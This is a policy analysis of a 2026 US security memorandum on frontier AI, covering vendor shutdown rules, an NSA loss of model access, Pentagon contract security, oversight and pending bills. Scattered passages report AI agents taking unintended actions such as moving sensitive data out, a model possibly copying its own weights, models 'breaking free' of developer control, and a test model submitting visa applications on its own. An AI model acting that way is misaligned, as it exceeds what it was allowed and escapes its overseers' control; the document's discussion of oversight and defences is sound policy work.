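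Those testers will be hard to find. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the testing plans. Earlier in the year, the group had found that the Pentagon's AI overhaul overlooked the importance of hiring people who understand the technology. Without such staff, an agency may have to rely on tests that the vendor designed and ran.

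### The rule against switching systems off

Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use.

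The sentence has two possible meanings. The phrase about approval may apply only to modifications, in which case a vendor would be barred from having any way to disable a system, even one it would use only with permission. The White House fact sheet applies the phrase to disabling and degrading as well, and requires the approval in advance. Officials will probably follow the fact sheet, because the stricter meaning would rule out most commercial cloud services.

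The word "capability" makes the requirement harder to meet by contract alone. A contract can forbid a vendor to switch a system off, but the vendor could still do so and pay damages afterward, and the contract doesn't bind foreign hackers. Section 2(c) lets agencies use "other means", so they can add technical protection. Agencies also need their own off switch. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, describes the rule in Nguyen and Horowitz as a ban on "kill switches", but also expects agencies to be able to cut off a system the moment it goes wrong.

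Rules for vendor changes are easiest to get wrong when a security fix is urgent. Suppose a vendor discovers on a Saturday night that a flaw in its server software lets outsiders read what analysts type. It has a fix ready, but installing it requires restarting the system and changing some of its code. Making the vendor wait for an official's approval would leave the system open to attack until Monday, but letting it install whatever it likes without asking would give it the power that Section 2(c) prohibits.

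Agencies can avoid delays by approving some repairs in advance. The contract could let a vendor fix server software at once, as long as the model's weights and instructions stay the same, the agency is notified immediately, and the old version remains available. Any change that affects the model's answers would have to be tested first. An official who can approve repairs should be on call at all hours, since a fix may need a decision outside office hours.

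The rule is also difficult to apply if a hacker copies the digital key that an agency's software uses to reach a model. Revoking the key would lock out the hacker, but it would also stop every analyst whose work depends on that software. Read literally, the rule could discourage a vendor from revoking the key. Yet leaving the key active may let the hacker disable or alter the system, which the rule also forbids.

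The vendor should be allowed to revoke a compromised key immediately and tell the agency at the same time. The agency can limit the disruption by giving each program its own key and keeping a spare ready, so that revoking one key interrupts only one program for a few minutes. If all the agency's programs share a key, the vendor has to either leave the compromised key active or cut off every program.

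A model hosted by its vendor can't fully satisfy the rule, because the vendor that owns the machines or the cloud company that rents them out can always turn them off. DiMolfetta notes that government "access" to a model may mean using a service the company controls or running a version inside a government environment. The agency controls the machines only when the government runs its own copy.

An agency that runs its own copy of a model needs its own chips and trained staff, and it may get new versions later than other customers. The copy also gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. The developer may want to encrypt the copy so that government employees can't read the weights, but a common way of doing this requires a key from the developer's system each time the model starts, so the developer could stop the model by withholding the key. To comply with Section 2(c), the agency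 would have to hold the key itself, and the developer would have to trust the agency with the weights, its most valuable property.

Models with published weights avoid that conflict because any agency can download one and keep it. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) supports such models partly because many governments hold data too sensitive to send to a vendor. Open models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. An agency could reasonably use a closed model for everyday work and keep a tested open model in case the closed one becomes unavailable. This would make an outage less damaging, although the vendor would still have the capability that the rule prohibits.

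### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

A week after the rule was issued, part of the NSA lost access to a model because of the government's own June 12 Commerce Department order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing the models inside or outside the United States (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic then shut off both models for every customer to ensure compliance (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*).

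Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5, according to two people familiar with the matter quoted in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), one of whom said some analysts had been notified. The agency's red teams thus lost a tool they had been using to look for weaknesses in the government's internal networks before foreign hackers found them. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him the model broke into almost all of the classified systems within hours. A US official later said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a security exercise.

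The outage was short and partial. One of Defense One's sources thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic got limited permission to restore Mythos 5 a few days before the Commerce Department lifted all the restrictions, and the company began restoring general access on July 1.

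Anthropic was obeying an export order and had not been attacked. Section 2(c) would not have helped, because it restricts companies and adversaries and doesn't mention other parts of the government. A clause requiring Anthropic to keep the service running would have been little use either, since a contract can't exempt a company from an export order.

A copy on the NSA's own machines might have kept working, but the agency would still have needed permission to use it. According to a US official cited by Defense One, the red teams were authorized to use the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected organizations early access. They lost that right when the access ended. An agency that depends on a model should therefore have its own agreement to use it, separate from any program for outside testers.

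The Commerce Department could also have prevented much of the disruption by exempting American government users from the start. This would have required finding out which agencies used Mythos, and Anthropic would have needed a way to serve them without its foreign staff. NSPM-11 doesn't require Commerce to warn the NSA before restricting a model. Requiring Commerce to consult the affected agencies first, except in an emergency, would do more to prevent a repeat than adding another clause to a vendor's contract.

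### Contract rules that could reach developers

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 could make some security measures for private models mandatory. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires, and then to include the requirements in its contracts. A developer could avoid these requirements by not selling to the Pentagon, but one that signs a contract would have to comply.

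The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers an AI system that the department acquires and "all associated components", including its weights, source code, training data and the methods used to develop it. The rules apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the department. The strictest tier is meant for the most capable AI, which attackers want most, and must give protection similar to that of national security systems.

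It is debatable whether this covers the developer's own servers. If the Pentagon buys a model for a classified network and the developer sells the same model to the public, both copies have the same weights. A thief who takes the public copy can study it for weaknesses and use them against the military one. The public copy is therefore a risk to the Pentagon, and Section 1513 also requires security in proportion to the harm that theft of the technology would cause. The developer could reply that the section concerns risks from the Pentagon's use of AI, and that the rules must be "narrowly tailored" to what each company does under its agreement.

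The broader reading seems better, because the listed components include development data and methods that would normally stay with the developer. But a duty to protect the commercial copy probably won't require the strictest tier. Millions of customers use that copy over the internet, and the Pentagon has to weigh the benefits of any requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

Even the broad reading leaves gaps:

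- An unreleased model that the Pentagon hasn't acquired is outside the definition, although it may be the one most worth stealing. The rules might still protect it indirectly if it shares code and methods with a model the Pentagon uses.
- A developer without a Pentagon agreement has no duties. A security partnership under Section 4(c) would not create them, unless the company also develops or hosts AI for the department under it.
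- A cloud company that rents machines only to the developer may have no agreement with the Pentagon. The developer would have to pass the requirements on in its own contract.
- The section covers the Pentagon, including the NSA, but not the CIA or the Department of Energy.

Timing is the main weakness. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Section 1513 requires a status report to Congress by June 16, 2026, but sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The law firm compares the framework with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the program that checks whether defense contractors protect sensitive information. A provision in the fiscal 2020 defense act started CMMC, but the department didn't finalize the program until the autumn of 2025.

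The new AI rules are supposed to extend existing programs such as CMMC where feasible, but on July 13 the Department of War (2026) suspended CMMC's second phase, which was due to begin on November 10. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), contracting officers had to remove the requirement for outside assessments and may now demand only self-assessments. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the suspension. Government-led checks continue during the suspension.

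Most of the complaints concerned the burden on small and medium-sized companies. They are a poor reason to let a frontier developer assess its own security. Such a developer can easily afford an outside assessment, and the loss from a theft would be far larger. The Pentagon could exempt small suppliers and still require independent tests for the few companies whose models belong in the strictest tier.

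Self-assessment has some value because, under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly misstates its compliance to get paid can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. The law firm Freshfields points to Justice Department settlements with contractors that accepted cybersecurity terms and didn't meet them. The risk of liability gives a developer's lawyers a strong reason to read the requirements carefully, but it does little when a company honestly overestimates its defenses.

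The Pentagon can negotiate security terms without waiting for the general rules, in its next contract with each of the eight companies that agreed in May to supply its classified networks. The terms could require the company to report the theft of any copy of the model's weights. The Pentagon would have to offer something in return, perhaps more money or a longer contract, and a developer with plenty of other customers could still refuse.

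## Checking whether the directive has been carried out

Both deadlines in NSPM-11, September 3 and October 3, 2026, have passed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials met them, because most of the security tasks don't require publishing anything.

### What would count as evidence

Under the White House text, officials are expected to publish some documents but may keep others private. The absence of a public document is therefore stronger evidence that a task has not been done when the document was meant to be published.

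| Task | Evidence that officials did it | Does the text call for publication? | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company partnerships, 4(c) | Signed agreements and a record of help delivered | No | Very little |
| Governance policy, 3(c) | A policy that agencies follow and report on | Officials must "issue" it, perhaps only to agencies | Possible delay |
| Baseline practices, 5(e) | Written guidance and inspections against it | Yes, after a review | Delay in writing or in review |
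| Testing methods, 5(f) | Methods that more than one agency uses | "Where appropriate" | Delay or classification |
| Computing roadmap, 4(b) | Chosen sites, budget requests, construction contracts | No | Little before the next budget |
| Classified annex, 3(d) | Confirmation from an official or a congressional committee | No | Nothing |
| Rule against supplier shutdowns, 2(c) | New contract clauses and a test of them | No | Possible inaction, though the rule has no deadline |

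The baseline strategy is the best test of whether officials are on schedule, but October 3 was only the deadline for writing it. Four officials in the president's office then review it, with no time limit, so it could still be under review in December even if the lead officials finished on time. An outsider could find out whether they met the deadline by asking when the reviewers received the strategy, and the answer would not reveal its contents.

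Some of the testing methods should be secret. If a test used satellite photographs of a particular missile launcher, an enemy who saw it would learn what American analysts look for. But a supplier has to know roughly what tests its product must pass, so a reviewer could ask the Pentagon's AI suppliers whether they have seen any of the methods. If none has, agencies are probably not using the methods yet.

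Spending on the roadmap should appear in budgets. The president's next budget request, for the fiscal year that starts in October 2027, is due in early February. Military construction projects normally appear there by location, and so would a large computing facility at an Energy Department laboratory. If neither the military nor the Energy Department asks for money, the roadmap probably hasn't gone beyond planning. A facility for an intelligence agency could be in the classified part of the budget, where only Congress would see it.

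Because Section 4(c) sets so few requirements for a partnership, a reviewer should count one only if there is a signed agreement and an agency has already delivered some help under it. Developers are the other possible source of evidence, since they can announce a partnership unless their agreement forbids it.

New contracts will show whether agencies are applying the rule against supplier shutdowns, but a contract clause alone is weak evidence. An agency could also test a system by disconnecting it from its supplier for an hour and seeing what still works.

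### The NSA's dealings with companies since June

The best-documented contacts between the government and AI developers since June concern testing, using and controlling models. Tucker (2026) reported on August 5, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Measures against a model that escapes its developer's control might also hinder a thief, for instance by limiting outgoing data, but their existence does not show that anyone designed them to prevent theft.

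Later that month, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba described extensive talks with frontier developers. "We want access to all the models," he told a conference in Maryland. The kinds of access DiMolfetta describes would let the agency use a model or test classified networks with it, but would not protect the developer's copy. Kosiba also did not show that the voluntary program for testing models before release was fully working.

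The NSA has its own uses for the models, so it would want access even if nobody had ever tried to steal one. According to DiMolfetta, current and former officials told The New York Times that, besides testing American networks with Mythos, the agency was studying how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

The September advisory on Chinese distillation is closer to the purpose of Section 4(c), and some of its detail probably came from the developers. If so, the agencies were exchanging useful information with at least some companies before the October deadline. But they could have done so without a new agreement, and companies that have no partnership can also read a public warning.

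On October 20 the NSA (2026), CISA, Commerce's testing center and others published ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions that their users did not intend, such as moving sensitive data to an outside system. Following the practices would better prepare a developer for a model that tried to copy its own weights, but the guidance does not deal with foreign spies, and the announcement does not mention NSPM-11. The NSA's part came from its "Super Intelligence Security Center", which appears to be the AI Security Center under a new name, so the Center's work under Section 4(c) may be listed under either name.

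The strongest claim came on December 6, when VandeHei reported that the NSA sometimes slows the unreleased models it examines. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and said it was not entirely clear why officials keep it quiet. He did not identify the models the administration has rejected or pulled back, or its legal basis for doing so.

This is good evidence that the NSA works closely with the leading developers, but poor evidence that their models are safe from theft. The NSA could persuade a developer to postpone a release because the model is alarmingly good at hacking, yet the testers may never have asked how many employees can copy the weights. The weights would stay on the same servers with the same security, and a thief would have more time to steal a model that nobody else has.

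An agency could also spend a year improving a developer's defenses without testing the developer's model, and outsiders who looked only for news of testing would wrongly conclude that the agency had done nothing. VandeHei mentions security in passing, writing that the companies "secure and police themselves". That is consistent with Section 4(c), which leaves companies in charge, but it doesn't show how much help they are getting.

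### The Super Intelligence Force and who leads

On October 4, one day after the partnerships were due, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

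The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). The period began on October 15, when the group met and adopted its charter (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026), so it should end on February 12, 2027. At that meeting, the leaders commissioned a study from the president's outside science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Model theft could come under the first or third, but it is not listed separately.

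The task force does not change anyone's duties under NSPM-11, so the four lead officials still share responsibility for the partnerships. In practice, Clayton now has a stronger claim to lead them, because he is one of the four and has direct access to the president on AI. He also oversees the NSA's intelligence work. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Clayton.

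Clayton could use that position to fix a weakness in Section 4(c), which doesn't name a lead official. He could, for example, give each developer one person to call, who would bring in the NSA for hacking problems and the Energy Department for data center problems. But the NSA also answers to the Secretary of War, and neither the Energy Secretary nor the NSA Director is among the task force's leaders. If Clayton wanted the Energy Department's engineers to inspect private cooling plants, he would have to persuade their secretary or ask the White House to intervene.

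He also has to manage a divided administration. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as encouraging some oversight, while Michael and Trump's adviser David Sacks worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Curi also reports that the Commerce Department manages the voluntary model reviews. That is compatible with VandeHei's account, since the NSA could do much of the examining in a process Commerce runs, but it shows that the lines of authority are unclear. Kupor told Curi that the task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies.

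As one of the group's projects, Michael is building a system through which AI companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. This could matter a great deal for theft, because a developer with no duty to report stolen weights would at least have somewhere to report them. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that kept quiet. The group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. To be useful against spies, the system would need to cover the copying of weights explicitly and set a reporting deadline in hours.

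The administration otherwise relies on companies to police themselves. In September, AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House that Trump calls "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). These audits cover model safety, but a company could easily ask its auditor to check the security of its weights too, and the government could request this under Section 4(c).

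Kupor and other officials argue that audits and reports to corporate boards can be as powerful as government oversight, because a company that misleads its investors may violate securities law. They have a point about theft, since investors would lose heavily if a rival got a company's best model. But securities law only punishes false or incomplete statements about security, so a company can have weak defenses and still comply by describing them in accurate but vague terms.

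### Staff and money

Because NSPM-11 provides no funds, agencies have to take staff and money for the partnerships from other work. A basic program would not cost much. Suppose that each year agencies tested a dozen companies, with ten people spending six weeks on each, and surveyed 100 data centers, with five people spending four weeks on each. The tests would take 720 weeks of work and the surveys 2,000. At 46 working weeks a year, that comes to about 59 full-time employees, or roughly $18 million a year if each costs $300,000.

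The NSA could find that sum in its existing budget. Tens of thousands of people work in the compound at Fort Meade, Maryland, that holds its headquarters, but the agency is short of people who can imitate a hostile state inside a modern AI company's network. The same people are the natural choice to test unreleased models, look for holes in military networks and respond to the recent encryption discoveries. If the NSA goes ahead with the clearance requirement for AI work on cryptography that The Jerusalem Post describes, clearance investigators will also have more work.

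AI may free some time for analysts. According to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, expects it to help them evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than they can now, when the work can take days or weeks. That could produce more warnings for developers. AI would help less with site visits and personnel vetting, where someone has to inspect a building or interview an applicant's former colleagues.

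Clayton's office, ODNI, is in a weaker position than the NSA. The Director of National Intelligence has more lead roles in the security tasks than any other official, yet under Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, ODNI planned to shrink by nearly 50 percent and save at least $700 million a year. It had already shrunk by nearly 30 percent when it published the plan. At Clayton's confirmation hearing in July, a senator urged him to restore three closed centers, including one that combined intelligence on cyber threats. Clayton promised only to assess whether more resources were needed, MeriTalk reported.

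The hearing took place 40 days after Trump signed NSPM-11, so a third of the time for the partnerships had passed before the Senate could confirm a permanent director.

Supporters of the cuts would say the office was never meant to do this work itself. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has long favored shrinking or abolishing it and wants its officers back at their home agencies, according to The Washington Times (2026). An analyst who returns to the NSA can still study Chinese hackers. But Section 4(c) requires four large organizations to coordinate their approaches to the same few companies, and coordination is the office's main purpose. With fewer staff, it will have more trouble stopping the Pentagon and the Energy Department from sending a developer two different agreements.

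### The argument over secrecy and civilian oversight

VandeHei supports the NSA's involvement because he considers it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models aggressively and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. He calls the recent cooperation "smart, proactive thinking". Secrecy also has practical advantages. A company will speak more freely about a weakness if its competitors won't read about it, and a published list of weaknesses would help thieves.

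Civilian agencies can do some of the work as well as the NSA. The Energy Department evaluated an Anthropic model in a Top Secret environment in 2024, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of a civilian ministry, regularly tests the most advanced models. The NSA's advantage in protecting models is its intelligence on foreign hackers, which a civilian body could not collect. That is a good reason for the NSA to provide the warnings, but a weaker reason for it to judge whether its own program works.

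Critics object to the concentration of power in the testing program under Executive Order 14409. The NSA director both sets the secret standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that independent research centers the government funds for technical work, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while cleared officials still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing "trusted partners".

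The research centers already have secure buildings and qualified staff, so the plan is affordable, though it would add time to each assessment. They are independent of the AI companies because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They are less independent of the Pentagon, which pays several of them, and those centers may hesitate to embarrass the NSA. It would therefore be sensible to send a center's findings to Congress and the agency at the same time.

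EPIC, a civil-liberties group, accuses NSPM-11 of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy laws. AI companies hold an enormous number of private conversations, and a partnership brings an intelligence agency closer to the networks that store them. Kosiba says a human will always "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law. That is some reassurance, but the people checking work for the NSA, and the public can't see the results. An agreement could reassure the public more by barring the agency from customers' conversations altogether, since it rarely needs them to protect the weights.

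Nguyen and Horowitz, both former officials, want Congress to act, but for different reasons. Nguyen supports testing inside the government but says a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. He wants Congress to write the directive's main elements into law and to fund talent, computing and independent evaluation. Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to restrain itself, and urges Congress to keep watching national security uses of AI through the defense bill.

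Much of this dispute would be easier to resolve if officials treated operational details separately from totals and deadlines. The NSA has good reason to hide which server at OpenAI is vulnerable or how it learned of a Chinese operation, but very little reason to hide how many companies it has helped or whether it has met a deadline that the White House published. A foreign spy would gain almost nothing from knowing that, say, nine developers had signed agreements. The NSA should lead on threat intelligence and the hardest attack tests, while a separate body checks the program and publishes the totals.

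### What Congress might require

Members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by early December, and none is law. Transformer, an AI policy news site, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would therefore give a civilian department much of the authority the NSA now exercises informally.

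They differ in how far they go:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions of their models against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

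These powers mainly address what a model might do, so they would protect weights only indirectly. The regulator could give developers a strong incentive to protect weights by making good security a condition of approval under the MONITOR Act. But approval comes just before release, and thieves may want the model months earlier, while the developer is still training it. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would be there sooner. They might notice that an engineer keeps a copy of the weights on a laptop, if their job includes looking for such things. They would also add to the number of people with access, and a foreign service could try to recruit them.

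The liability rule would probably not cover harm done with a stolen model. If a criminal gang stole a model and deliberately used it to attack a hospital, the model would be doing what its user intended. A court might therefore not treat the attack as an unintended action by the developer's model, even if the developer had guarded the weights poorly. Congress could fix this by making developers liable for harm that follows from a theft they could reasonably have prevented.

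The annual defense and intelligence bills are a quicker route, since Congress passes a defense bill every year and already uses it to set security rules for AI suppliers. In early December, lawmakers were considering adding stricter chip export controls to the defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Such controls could limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief could run, but they would not prevent the theft. The House version would also extend the law that protects companies when they share signs of a cyberattack, and the partnerships need that extension more urgently than the export controls.

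Neither of those provisions would require a developer to reach a particular security level. The defense bill could move toward such a requirement by setting the missing deadline for the contract rules under Section 1513 of last year's act. The intelligence bill would be a good place to add a budget line for the partnerships and a yearly report on them. Both could go in that bill's classified annex, so Congress could check the details without publishing them.

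### Measures for an outside reviewer

A reviewer with access to classified records, such as an inspector general or the staff of a congressional committee, could learn a lot from a few numbers. Some of these could be published as totals. But test results should go to Congress confidentially, because with only about a dozen companies involved, a report that eleven of twelve passed would lead people to try to identify the one that failed.

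- How many of the companies that hold frontier weights have signed an agreement and received help under it? The reviewer should draw up the list of companies independently and include the cloud companies.
- When did outside testers last attack each partner's defenses, and did they reach the weights?
- How many of the serious weaknesses they found has the company fixed, with a second test to confirm it?
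- How many days pass between the moment an agency learns of a threat and the moment the company can act on it? If the NSA identifies a hostile address on a Monday and the developer receives it in usable form nine days later, the attack may be over.
- How many full-time staff and how much money has each of the four lead officials assigned to the partnerships, and how many companies are waiting for help?
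- How many agencies pass a surprise inspection against the baseline?
- How many thefts and attempted thefts did companies report? This number needs care, because a rise may mean that companies have become better at noticing.
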